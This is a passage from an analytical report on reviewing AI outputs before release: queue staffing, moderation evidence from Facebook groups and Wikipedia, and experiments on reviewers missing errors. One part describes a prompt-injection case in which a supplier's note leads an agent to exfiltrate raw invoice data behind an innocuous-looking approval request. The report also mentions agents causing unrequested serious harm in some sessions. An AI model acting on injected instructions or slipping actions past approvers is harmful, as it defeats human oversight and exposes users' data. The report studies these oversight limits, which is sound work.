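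Uneven splits are worse. If seven reviewers read English and three read Portuguese, and 90 English and 70 Portuguese items arrive each hour, the total is still 160, which the ten could handle if they all read both languages. But the three Portuguese reviewers can process only 60 items an hour, so their backlog grows by 10 an hour while the English reviewers are idle more than a third of the time. Reviewers who read both languages can prevent much of this by moving to whichever queue is longer. This matters for chatbots because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users on individual plans mainly use a language other than English.

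Items that only one specialist can check must wait for that person. If a team's only pharmacist can check 20 items an hour and 15 arrive each hour, they wait nine minutes on average, even if the pharmacist does nothing else. If the pharmacist is ill, they wait until the next day.

Dividing the work can still be right if it makes reviews faster. Reporters at Bergens Tidende check summaries of their own stories, so in effect each has a separate queue. Suppose ten people each take one minute per item because they know the subject, while a shared team takes three. At 160 arrivals an hour, the average wait is about 0.4 minutes with ten separate queues and 0.6 minutes with the shared team, and the separate reviewers spend a third as much time on the work.

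### Which items go first

Reviewing urgent items first can greatly shorten their wait without extra staff. Suppose 19 of the 190 items arriving each hour are urgent, and reviewers take these first but always finish the item they are on. The average wait for urgent items falls from five minutes to about 16 seconds, while the average for the other 171 rises to about 5.5 minutes.

This works because few items are urgent. Prioritizing items doesn't add capacity, and if all items take equally long to review on average, the average wait across the queue stays the same. If the operator marks 90% of items as urgent, those wait 1.7 minutes and the other 10% wait 34 minutes. When the team is overloaded, at 210 arrivals an hour, urgent items can still get through promptly, but the backlog of ordinary items grows without limit.

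When review times differ, the order in which a reviewer takes items can reduce the average wait. If a one-minute item and a nine-minute item are waiting for the same reviewer, the second item waits one minute if the short one goes first and nine minutes if the long one does. A classic rule therefore ranks items by the harm each hour of delay causes, divided by the expected review time, so a long item goes first only if delaying it would cause enough harm.

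The rule is hard to apply when nobody knows in advance how much harm a delay will do. On a social network, that harm depends on how many people see a harmful post before its removal. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that a post's future views are uncertain and don't rise in the regular way that the usual proofs assume. Makhijani and colleagues describe how Facebook's software uses predicted views and can reorder the queue as new information comes in.

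An operator who holds AI outputs before release should rank them by how fast they lose value, not by how dangerous they look. Facebook's posts can gather viewers while they wait for review, so it makes sense to review the ones most likely to do harm first. A faulty draft harms no one while it is held, but the delay hurts people whose sound outputs arrive late. A hospital would review a draft about chest pain before one about a repeat prescription, even if the second draft is more likely to be wrong.

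Makhijani and colleagues warn that strict ranking can also leave a low-ranked queue without reviewers if its reviewers can work on a higher-ranked one. One remedy they tested raises an item's score as it waits. Giving more weight to waiting time reduced missed deadlines but lengthened the wait for the most urgent jobs.

Another remedy is to reserve some of the reviewers' time for lower-ranked work. The simulation divided the queues into three groups and compared strict ranking with a fixed split, in which 40% of assignments went to the middle group and 60% to the other two, which contained most of the valuable jobs. Strict ranking did better with few reviewers, because nearly all their effort went to the top group. The fixed split did better once there were more reviewers, because they reached valuable jobs in the bottom group that strict ranking would have left until last. An operator would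 probably need to switch from strict ranking to a fixed split as the team grows.

### Reviewing every reply from a chatbot

The largest services produce too many outputs for people to review them all, even if waiting times are ignored. Reviewing a billion outputs a day at 30 seconds each takes about 8.3 million hours of work daily. If each reviewer does six productive hours a day, that requires about 1.4 million reviewers on duty every day. The operator has to employ about 1.9 million if each works five days a week.

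*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, says users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second. Samaa TV's *ChatGPT hits 700M weekly users over 4x from last year* reports a higher figure from OpenAI of more than three billion, covering all ChatGPT products. That figure came with an announcement about weekly users, which Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes with the date 4 August 2025. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, by the marketing company Superlines, still treats 2.5 billion as the latest official count, so the two figures give a reasonable range.

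If each message gets one reply and each reply takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing the replies to 2.5 billion messages a day would take about 3.5 million reviewers working each day, and three billion would take about 4.2 million. If reviewers work five-day weeks, covering three billion messages a day would mean employing 5.8 million people. More than a million of them would have to be reviewing at any moment, with more at busy times.

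Today's number is probably higher. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with 700 million when the company announced three billion messages a day. If each user sends as many messages as before, the total is now about 5.1 billion a day, which would take 7.1 million people to review. This is a rough projection, because the newer user count may cover a different mix of products and people's habits change.

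Reviewing faster doesn't solve the problem. At five seconds per reply, three billion replies would still take nearly 700,000 reviewers, and five seconds is hardly enough to read a long answer, let alone check it. A very large pool of reviewers would make random surges easier to absorb, since a workload that keeps a million reviewers busy on average varies by chance by only about a thousand reviewers. But the pool would still have to do a million hours of work every hour.

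Facebook had thousands of reviewers when Makhijani and colleagues described its system. If ten thousand people each checked one reply every 30 seconds for six hours a day, they could review 7.2 million replies a day. That is about one in 400 of ChatGPT's three billion daily replies, so even with that many reviewers, an operator would have to choose which replies to hold.

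## What happened when platforms held posts for approval

No company could hire enough people to read every reply from the largest chatbots, but many online communities hold posts until a person approves them. Researchers have measured the results in thousands of Facebook groups, whose leaders can hold every member's post, and in 17 editions of Wikipedia, which hold only edits from users who have not yet earned trust. The biggest social media platforms mostly publish posts first and remove some later, so their figures show what happens at scale without prior approval.

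### Facebook groups

Facebook group administrators can switch on "post approvals", which hides each new post from other members until an administrator or moderator accepts it. In *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (2022), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied 8,767 groups that switched the setting on in spring and summer 2021 and changed no other moderation setting. Cheng worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, and Horta Ribeiro did most of the work as an intern there.

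Leaders usually adopted approvals when a group was in trouble. Comments and complaints had grown faster than in other groups over the previous four weeks, and the number of posts that members reported jumped the day before the change. A surge of complaints may pass by itself, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used propensity score matching, pairing each group that adopted approvals with one that looked equally likely to adopt them but did not. They estimated that likelihood from each group's characteristics, its activity and moderation over the four weeks, and its activity on the day of the change, up to the hour it was made.

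The table gives averages for the groups that adopted approvals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published per day | About 80 | About 30 |
| Posts submitted per day | About 80 | 76 on day 1, 58 on day 28 |
| Comments per day | 402 | 233 on day 28 |
| Comments per post | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Share of posts that members reported | 0.75% | 0.10% |
| Share of leaders' time spent in moderation tools | About 25% | About 45% |

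By the fourth week, members were submitting about 22 fewer posts a day, and about 28 of the 58 they did submit each day did not appear. The average group approved about 63% of its posts. The share across all posts was only 52% (30 of 58), probably because busy groups count for more in that calculation and approved a smaller share.

Leaders held back far more posts than members would have reported. In the matched groups without approvals, members reported about 0.6% of posts. At that rate, they would have reported about one submitted post every three days, while leaders left 28 a day unpublished. Some of those were presumably adverts or repeats that a leader would otherwise have deleted. Others may have been sound posts, or posts that nobody checked. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used aggregate data and did not judge individual posts, so the number of false rejections is unknown.

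The fall in reports is the best evidence that the remaining posts were better. Reports also fell in the matched groups, from 0.78% to 0.60%, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. But the drop to 0.10% in the groups that held posts for approval is much larger. The rise in comments per post is weaker evidence, because total comments fell by 42% and members may have had fewer posts to comment on.

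Four weeks after their groups adopted post approvals, leaders spent about as much time in the groups as before, but nearly half of it went to moderation tools. If the total stayed constant, time in the tools rose by 80%, and time for everything else, such as answering members, fell by about a quarter. Leaders may have previously done some of this moderation outside the tools, since leaders without approvals also vet posts informally as they browse. Groups that adopted approvals also tended to appoint slightly more leaders.

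The extra work fell on leaders of large groups. In the largest quarter of groups, those with more than about 24,000 members, each leader spent 0.15 standard deviations more time in the group after the change, while leaders of small groups spent less. The number of posts also fell more in the largest groups, by 0.79 standard deviations compared with 0.35 across all groups.

A quarter of the groups took less than 1.2 hours on average to accept a post, half took less than 2.7 hours, and the slowest quarter took more than 5.75 hours. These times leave out posts that nobody accepted. Faster approval took more of leaders' time, which rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the fastest groups. Posting fell somewhat further in the slower groups. Waiting may put people off, but slow groups may also differ in other ways. Reports fell whether a group was quick or slow, strict or lenient.

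The researchers found no good match for 1,426 of the groups, or 16%, and these may have been the ones with the most unusual problems. Matching can't account for anything Facebook did not record. For example, an administrator who switches on approvals may have decided that week to be stricter in general, and would perhaps have deleted more posts even without the setting. The study followed groups for only four weeks afterwards, which is too short to learn whether volunteers tire of reviewing posts.

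### How Wikipedia holds edits

Wikipedia's system, FlaggedRevs, is more selective. It sorts editors into trusted and untrusted, with the untrusted including everyone without an account and most people with new ones. German Wikipedia, which adopted the system first, in 2008, automatically trusts an account after 300 edits and 30 edit comments. Trusted editors' changes normally appear at once, while untrusted editors' changes join a queue. Readers see the last approved version of the article until a reviewer accepts, corrects or undoes those changes.

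One held edit can delay others. If a trusted editor improves an article that already has an edit waiting, readers see neither change until someone reviews the first.

To measure the effects, Tran and colleagues used an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a break in a trend at the moment something changes. They took monthly figures from the 17 editions for a year before and a year after each switched the system on, and fitted this model:

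Y = β₀ + β_w × time + β₁ × on + β₂ × on × time + error

Y is the outcome, such as the number of edits that month, and β_w is each edition's own trend. The variable "on" is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, so β₁ measures the immediate jump and β₂ measures any change in the trend afterwards. Because some editions, such as German, are far bigger than others, such as Interlingua, the researchers expressed each outcome in standard deviations of that edition's monthly figures.

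The main outcome was the number of bad edits that were public before another editor undid them. It fell by 1.27 standard deviations overall and by 1.78 for editors without accounts. The 1.78 drop is close to the largest the method could find, which is about 2. A drop of that size would occur if the number fell in a single step from one constant level to another.

Part of that result follows from the design, because a queue hides every edit until someone approves it. The figure still shows that reviewers seldom approved an edit that another editor later had to undo, but not how often they approved mistakes that nobody noticed.

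FlaggedRevs didn't lead people to make better edits. Editors undid about the same share of contributions as before, so the reviewers' work didn't get easier. This may be partly because it does not show people whether a reviewer has accepted or rejected their edit.

Participation changed little. The number of edits by people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations, while edits by newly registered users did not change. Tran and colleagues write that the fall does not meet the stricter significance threshold they used to account for running several tests, but its p-value of 0.003 is below that threshold of 0.00625, so it appears to pass. Across nearly two million newcomers, the system made people slightly less likely to return. Among registered newcomers whose first edit did not get through, the return rate fell by about 2% from 67%.

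These small effects are somewhat uncertain. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a sudden change of 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also had no comparison group of editions without FlaggedRevs, but the 17 editions adopted the system at different times, so a single outside event is less likely to explain the results.

Facebook groups lost a far larger share of their posts than Wikipedia did of its edits, probably because different people had to wait. A Facebook group with approvals can hold every ordinary member's post, while Wikipedia's regular editors, who do most of the work, hardly noticed the queue. Hungarian Wikipedia switched off FlaggedRevs, its review system, for a while in 2017 to see whether more newcomers would stay, and its administrators noticed no effect.

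### Waiting times on Wikipedia

Most editions never adopted the system, which is odd if it hid bad edits and drove few people away. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, stopped installing it on new editions in April 2017, when about 25 had it. To find out why, Tran, Take and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation*, studied 67 documents, most of them long discussions among editors, and conducted seven interviews. One reason was that many editions could not keep up with reviews. The table shows some of the waiting times the researchers collected, in hours.

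| Wikipedia edition | Median | Average | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| Polish | 2 | 10 | 43 |
| Hungarian | 4 | 26 | 127 |
| Russian | 326 | 478 | 732 |
| Ukrainian | 648 | 1,493 | 4,073 |

The median wait for a Ukrainian edit was 27 days, and one in twenty edits waited more than five and a half months. These figures need caution, though, because the paper also lists a 35th percentile of 108 hours and a median of 42 hours for Esperanto, and a median can't be lower than the 35th percentile.

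Tran and colleagues describe the figures as waits for pages whose edits are still pending, and such a sample overrepresents slow edits. If 100 edits arrive each day, and 99 are reviewed within an hour while one waits 100 days, the queue at a random moment will hold about 100 slow edits and only four quick ones. The typical edit in the queue will have been there for weeks, even though nearly all edits are reviewed within an hour.

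The wait for approval on German Wikipedia can look very different depending on how it is measured. According to *Page review statistics* (2024), pages with pending edits on 29 June 2024 had been waiting an average of 12 days and 17 hours. For edits by people who were not logged in, the median wait was 29 minutes and the average was just under 27 hours.

However, several figures in the table seem to be of the second kind, and old. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Flagged revs Special:ValidationStatistics update doesn't work*, a bug report from 2017, volunteers found that the software kept saving the same review times. The Russian median had been stuck at 1,174,770 seconds, or 326 hours, since December 2016, and the Hungarian median dated from 2014. Both match the 2024 table, and both measure how long edits by people who were not logged in waited for review. According to a second Phabricator report,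 the Hungarian page shows an average of 80 days for pending pages next to an average of 26 hours for edits by people who were not logged in, and readers can't tell the two apart.

The Russian figure therefore probably isn't inflated by counting only edits still in the queue, but it dates from 2016. The Ukrainian figure looks more current because it differs from the one in the bug report, which was already 358 hours in April 2017, so long waits there have lasted for years. The best recent evidence on German Wikipedia is its own page from 2024, which gives a median wait of half an hour rather than two hours. But the slowest edits took longer than the older table suggests, with one in twenty waiting more than three and a half days.

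Russian editors could still use the page to see whether their queue was growing, because the bug did not affect the counts of articles with edits waiting. But they could not see whether edits were getting through review faster or slower than before. Volunteers wrote patches, but nobody was responsible for the software, and developers abandoned two of the patches after three years without a review.

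### English Wikipedia's smaller queue

English Wikipedia considered FlaggedRevs in 2009 and decided it had too few editors to check changes across hundreds of thousands of articles. Some members also objected on principle, saying FlaggedRevs would create a class of reviewers with power over everyone else on a site that had always let anyone edit. Others worried about losing newcomers when the number of active editors was already falling.

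After years of trials and votes, English Wikipedia's community settled on a reduced version called Pending Changes, which it has used since December 2012. It runs on the same software, but administrators switch it on only for selected articles that attract vandals, mainly ones that people seldom edit. The usual alternative is to stop new and unregistered users from editing those articles, so the queue lets more people contribute, whereas German Wikipedia's queue restricts contributions because it covers every article.

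The smaller queue seems to keep up. Wikipedia's help page on pending changes sets a limit of "at most a few hours" for a review. Reviewers sometimes miss that target, but according to the page, edits rarely waited more than a day or two as of February 2025. On the morning of 19 February 2026, the counter on Wikipedia's guideline on reviewing pending changes showed zero pages, though a single count doesn't show how long earlier edits had waited.

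Indonesian Wikipedia had used the full system, and in 2017 its members voted for the same remedy, a change to the English arrangement. The foundation's developers misunderstood the request, partly because of the language gap, and took four years to carry it out.

Finnish Wikipedia kept its system and automated much of the checking. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Rewriting PendingChangesBot from PHP to Python*, a bot from 2016 handles the "huge backlog" there, and volunteers have been rewriting it for other editions. The new version's rules let the bot approve an edit if, for example, it changes only references or restores text that a reviewer has already accepted. The bot leaves an edit for a person if it removes all of an article's categories or if a separate model predicts it will probably need undoing.

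### The large platforms

Facebook, TikTok and YouTube let most posts appear without a person approving them first. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires them to explain in a public database each decision to remove or restrict a post, and to publish regular summary reports. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports to use a common format, covering July to December 2025, in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. In those six months, the eight largest social media platforms entered 630 million decisions in the database, about 3.4 million a day.

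The table shows what three of the platforms reported about actions they took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules, and about how well their automated systems performed. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules. Recall is the system's catch rate, the share of rule-breaking posts that it flagged.

| Platform | Actions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
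| Facebook | 172 million | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 259 million | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 30 million | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy, the share of all posts that the system judged correctly, is the least useful of these measures. By YouTube's figures, its system missed nearly every rule-breaking post but was still right 98.9% of the time, because only about 1% of posts broke the rules. A system that never flagged anything would have scored almost the same. YouTube also reported that it caught 99.96% of rule-breaking adverts, so the low figure for other videos may be due more to an odd way of measuring than to a useless system. Facebook's figures imply that its automated systems miss about half of rule-breaking posts, even though their accuracy rounds to 100%.

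The volumes are uncertain too. TikTok reported 259 million actions but entered 169 million in the database. YouTube reported 30 million actions but entered fewer than 200,000 of the same kind.

The share of decisions recorded as automated can differ between the database and a platform's own reports. TikTok's decisions are mostly automated in both. Facebook and Instagram describe heavy use of automation in their reports but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual, although they took effect almost instantly, which Trujillo and colleagues call an inconsistency.

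TikTok's figures are the most complete. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and automated systems removed 94.1% of them with no human review. The company had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The remaining 5.9% is about 34,000 removals a day, or about nine a day per moderator. Moderators review more posts than that, because they also look at posts they leave up.

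Automation still makes many mistakes at this volume. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. At the same rate, the other 2.4% would amount to about 13,000 wrong removals a day in the first half of 2026. A small team could not have checked those removals in advance, but it could check the complaints afterwards, because far fewer people appeal than lose a post.

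According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the law took effect. The platforms reversed 30% of these, correcting almost 50 million mistakes by reviewing them again. The 30% rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a much more flattering number. It says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions of pieces of content" that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of everything people posted, not of everything Meta removed. If people produced 200 billion items, the figure would allow for almost 200 million wrong removals in three months, though the true number may be far lower.

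Reviewing after publication also leaves harmful posts up while they await review. In its first report under the EU's code on illegal hate speech, TikTok said it reviews 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today. About one flagged post in nine waits longer, and anyone can see it in the meantime unless an automated system has removed it.

Meta says on disinfocode.eu, where companies report what they do against disinformation, that it reviews every advert before publication and imposes an automatic 24-hour hold. Programs do part of the review and people do part of it, so a person doesn't necessarily see each advert. An advertiser can usually plan a day ahead, but someone replying to a friend would find a day's delay absurd. That difference is probably a large part of why Meta holds adverts and lets posts through.

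### Why some queues kept up

Platforms whose queues succeeded mostly limited what went into them. English Wikipedia holds edits to a small set of articles and clears them within a day or two, while editions that hold untrusted edits to every article have had backlogs of weeks or months. German Wikipedia has also made a broad queue work, but it has far more people who can review edits. In the 2022 study, it had 19,994 people with the right to review, compared with 2,422 on Russian Wikipedia, and by June 2024 it had 22,025.

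Giving editors the right to review does not ensure that they will. In the hour before German Wikipedia produced its statistics, at about two in the morning, its five most active reviewers checked 27 edits between them. Nobody assigns the work, so an edit waits until a volunteer takes an interest. Editors who discussed the system said that some reviewers skim every recent change for vandalism, while others check edits thoroughly but only on subjects they follow. If the first group passes over a difficult edit to an obscure article, it may be months before anyone from the second group sees it. This would explain why half of German edits clear within 30 minutes while a few take days. A company can avoid the problem by making somebody responsible for the oldest item in the queue.

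Reviewers also need to agree on what to check. Under FlaggedRevs, they are meant to check an edit for obvious vandalism, which takes seconds. A Polish moderator told Tran and colleagues that some reviewers were holding edits to a stricter standard of quality. One English editor wondered what a reviewer should do about a shocking claim that cites a printed book. Finding the book could take an afternoon. Checking facts slows the queue, but if reviewers only look for vandalism, readers may trust an approved article more than they should. German editors argued about this without agreeing on a rule.

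Operators of AI systems face the same choice, but it is harder for them. Much of what Wikipedia's reviewers reject is crude vandalism that anyone can spot. A language model's mistakes tend to come in fluent, polite prose, like the draft about norovirus, so a reviewer who looks only for obvious faults would miss most of them. Wikipedia's short median review time is therefore a poor guide to how fast people could review AI output properly.

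Leaders of Facebook groups had less to review when members submitted a quarter fewer posts. An AI operator can't count on a similar drop, so it has to ask the model for fewer drafts or hold fewer of them for approval.

When volunteers could not keep up with reviews, some of the smaller Wikipedias asked for and got a setting that shows readers the newest version of an article, reviewed or not. Articles stopped going out of date while edits waited in the queue, but readers could see vandalism again, and established editors had less reason to review anything. Those editions still have reviewers and a list of edits to check, but in practice they have gone back to publishing edits first and checking them later.

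## How often reviewers miss errors

Reviewing outputs before release protects people only if the reviewer notices the errors. In experiments with known errors, reviewers missed between a quarter and more than four fifths of them. Reviewers do better when they know the subject and can see the evidence, and worse when errors are rare or they have already approved a long run of harmless outputs.

### Counting misses and false rejections

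The table shows the four possible results of a review, using an invented batch of 1,000 outputs of which 20 are faulty.

| | Reviewer blocks or corrects it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty output | 12 caught | 8 missed | 20 |
| Sound output | 49 false rejections | 931 correct approvals | 980 |

The catch rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. The false rejection rate, the share of sound outputs that the reviewer blocks, is 49 ÷ 980, or 5%. For N outputs with a fault rate p and a catch rate d, the number of faulty outputs that reach people or take effect is:

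N × p × (1 − d)

If 2% of 1,000 outputs are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 8 faulty outputs are released. With live output and no other checks, all 20 are released. Halving the fault rate would reduce the number from 8 to 4, and so would raising the catch rate from 60% to 80%.

A catch rate means little without the false rejection rate, because a reviewer who blocks everything catches every fault. When faults are rare, even a reviewer with a low false rejection rate blocks many good outputs. The reviewer in the table blocks 61 outputs, 49 of which are fine.

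### One dangerous command

The largest of the experiments comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, runs commands on a programmer's computer and can stop to ask the user's permission first. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 professional testers whom the company hired through a research vendor.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested.

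Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that screens each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only the tester or only the check blocked, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
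| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Programmers might read more closely when their own files are at risk, although people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The results leave out false rejections, so a check that also blocked most harmless commands could have scored 89%. Willison adds that the automated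 check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use when it examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

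### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many click by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show this. If 3% of commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Someone who rejected 3% of commands at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 3% of the bad ones. An operator needs to know which commands were bad to tell these reviewers apart.

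Users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting, so they evidently don't approve everything. A plan concerns the user's own goals, which the user knows best, while a command may be code that takes effort to understand. Plans presumably also come up far less often. But users can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. The contrast with commands therefore suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but it doesn't prove that they catch more of the errors in them.

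The steps users take to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

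### Physicians and drafted replies

Biro and colleagues, whose test of 20 physicians appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, planted errors in four of the 18 drafted replies. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
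- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PC Med Project reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four faulty drafts. At that average rate, if 20 of every 1,000 drafts were faulty, reviewers would stop about seven and send the other 13.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, but only seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four physicians therefore edited each draft but left the error in, so edits were not proof of careful review.

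After the test, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. With only 20 physicians and four errors, the true catch rate could be quite different from the measured one. The physicians may have been less careful because the messages were fictitious and nobody's health depended on the answers, but they might do worse with a full inbox than in a quiet test.

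### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects reviewers from missing errors. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

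| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These percentages may understate how often radiologists caught a wrong suggestion, because they could reject it and then choose another wrong rating.

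In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions against applying the figures to real clinics. The suggestions did not come from a working AI system, they were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient was affected.

AI can also mislead a reviewer by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. An operator therefore can't assume that people will spot errors as well when checking a machine as they did when tested unaided.

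AI assistance can still improve results overall. A Swedish trial of 105,934 women compared AI-supported screening with the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and required 44% less reading work. Radiologists may well have missed some cancers because the AI missed them, but it helped them find a larger number of others.

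### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias explains part of the radiologists' results, but people may defer to human advice just as readily. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. Telling reviewers to distrust machines may therefore address only part of the problem.

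Many reviewers don't know enough to judge the output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch, and the instructions had warned that code could pass the tests and still be wrong. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

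Participants rarely realised that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Because reviewers are often confident even when they have missed a defect, an operator can't rely on them to ask for help when they need it.

Reviewers can also reject good output because they lack knowledge. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not measure this.

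Even an expert will miss an error that the screen doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

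They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
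| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen may not be better than the full log, since after statistical adjustment the data are also compatible with no difference. False rejections also rose, so some of the gain may have come from reviewers being more suspicious, but catches rose much more.

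That trade looks less attractive when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and these rates stay the same. With the best screen, users would catch about eight of the unsafe requests instead of four or five, but they would wrongly block about 140 safe requests instead of 82.

In interviews before the programming study, regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were rushed or when a task seemed unimportant. In the study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code, so the difference in checking time was less than 5 minutes.

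Skimming can be reasonable if errors are rare and do little harm. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking everything saves time only if more than 4.5% of the drafts (27 ÷ 600) are faulty. The test used an AI reviewer, but the same calculation applies to a person. Skimming can go wrong in an organisation where the reviewer saves the 27 minutes and somebody else loses the ten hours.

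Anthropic's testers may have blocked fewer commands later in a session because they were tired or because they had learned what to expect. A person who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. A break would help with tiredness but not change that expectation.

### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common, but they also called more healthy cells cancerous.

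The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells in each block, so part of their behaviour was sensible. If nine cells in ten are healthy, "healthy" is usually the right answer when in doubt. But it is a bad answer if missing a cancer does far more harm than a false alarm.

Reviewers may be less effective when an AI system is more reliable. Suppose the share of outputs that are faulty falls from 10% to 1% and, as a result, reviewers catch only 25% of the faulty ones instead of 50%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the number of faulty ones released drops from 50 to seven or eight. But the reviewers still read all 1,000, and they now stop two or three faulty outputs instead of 50.

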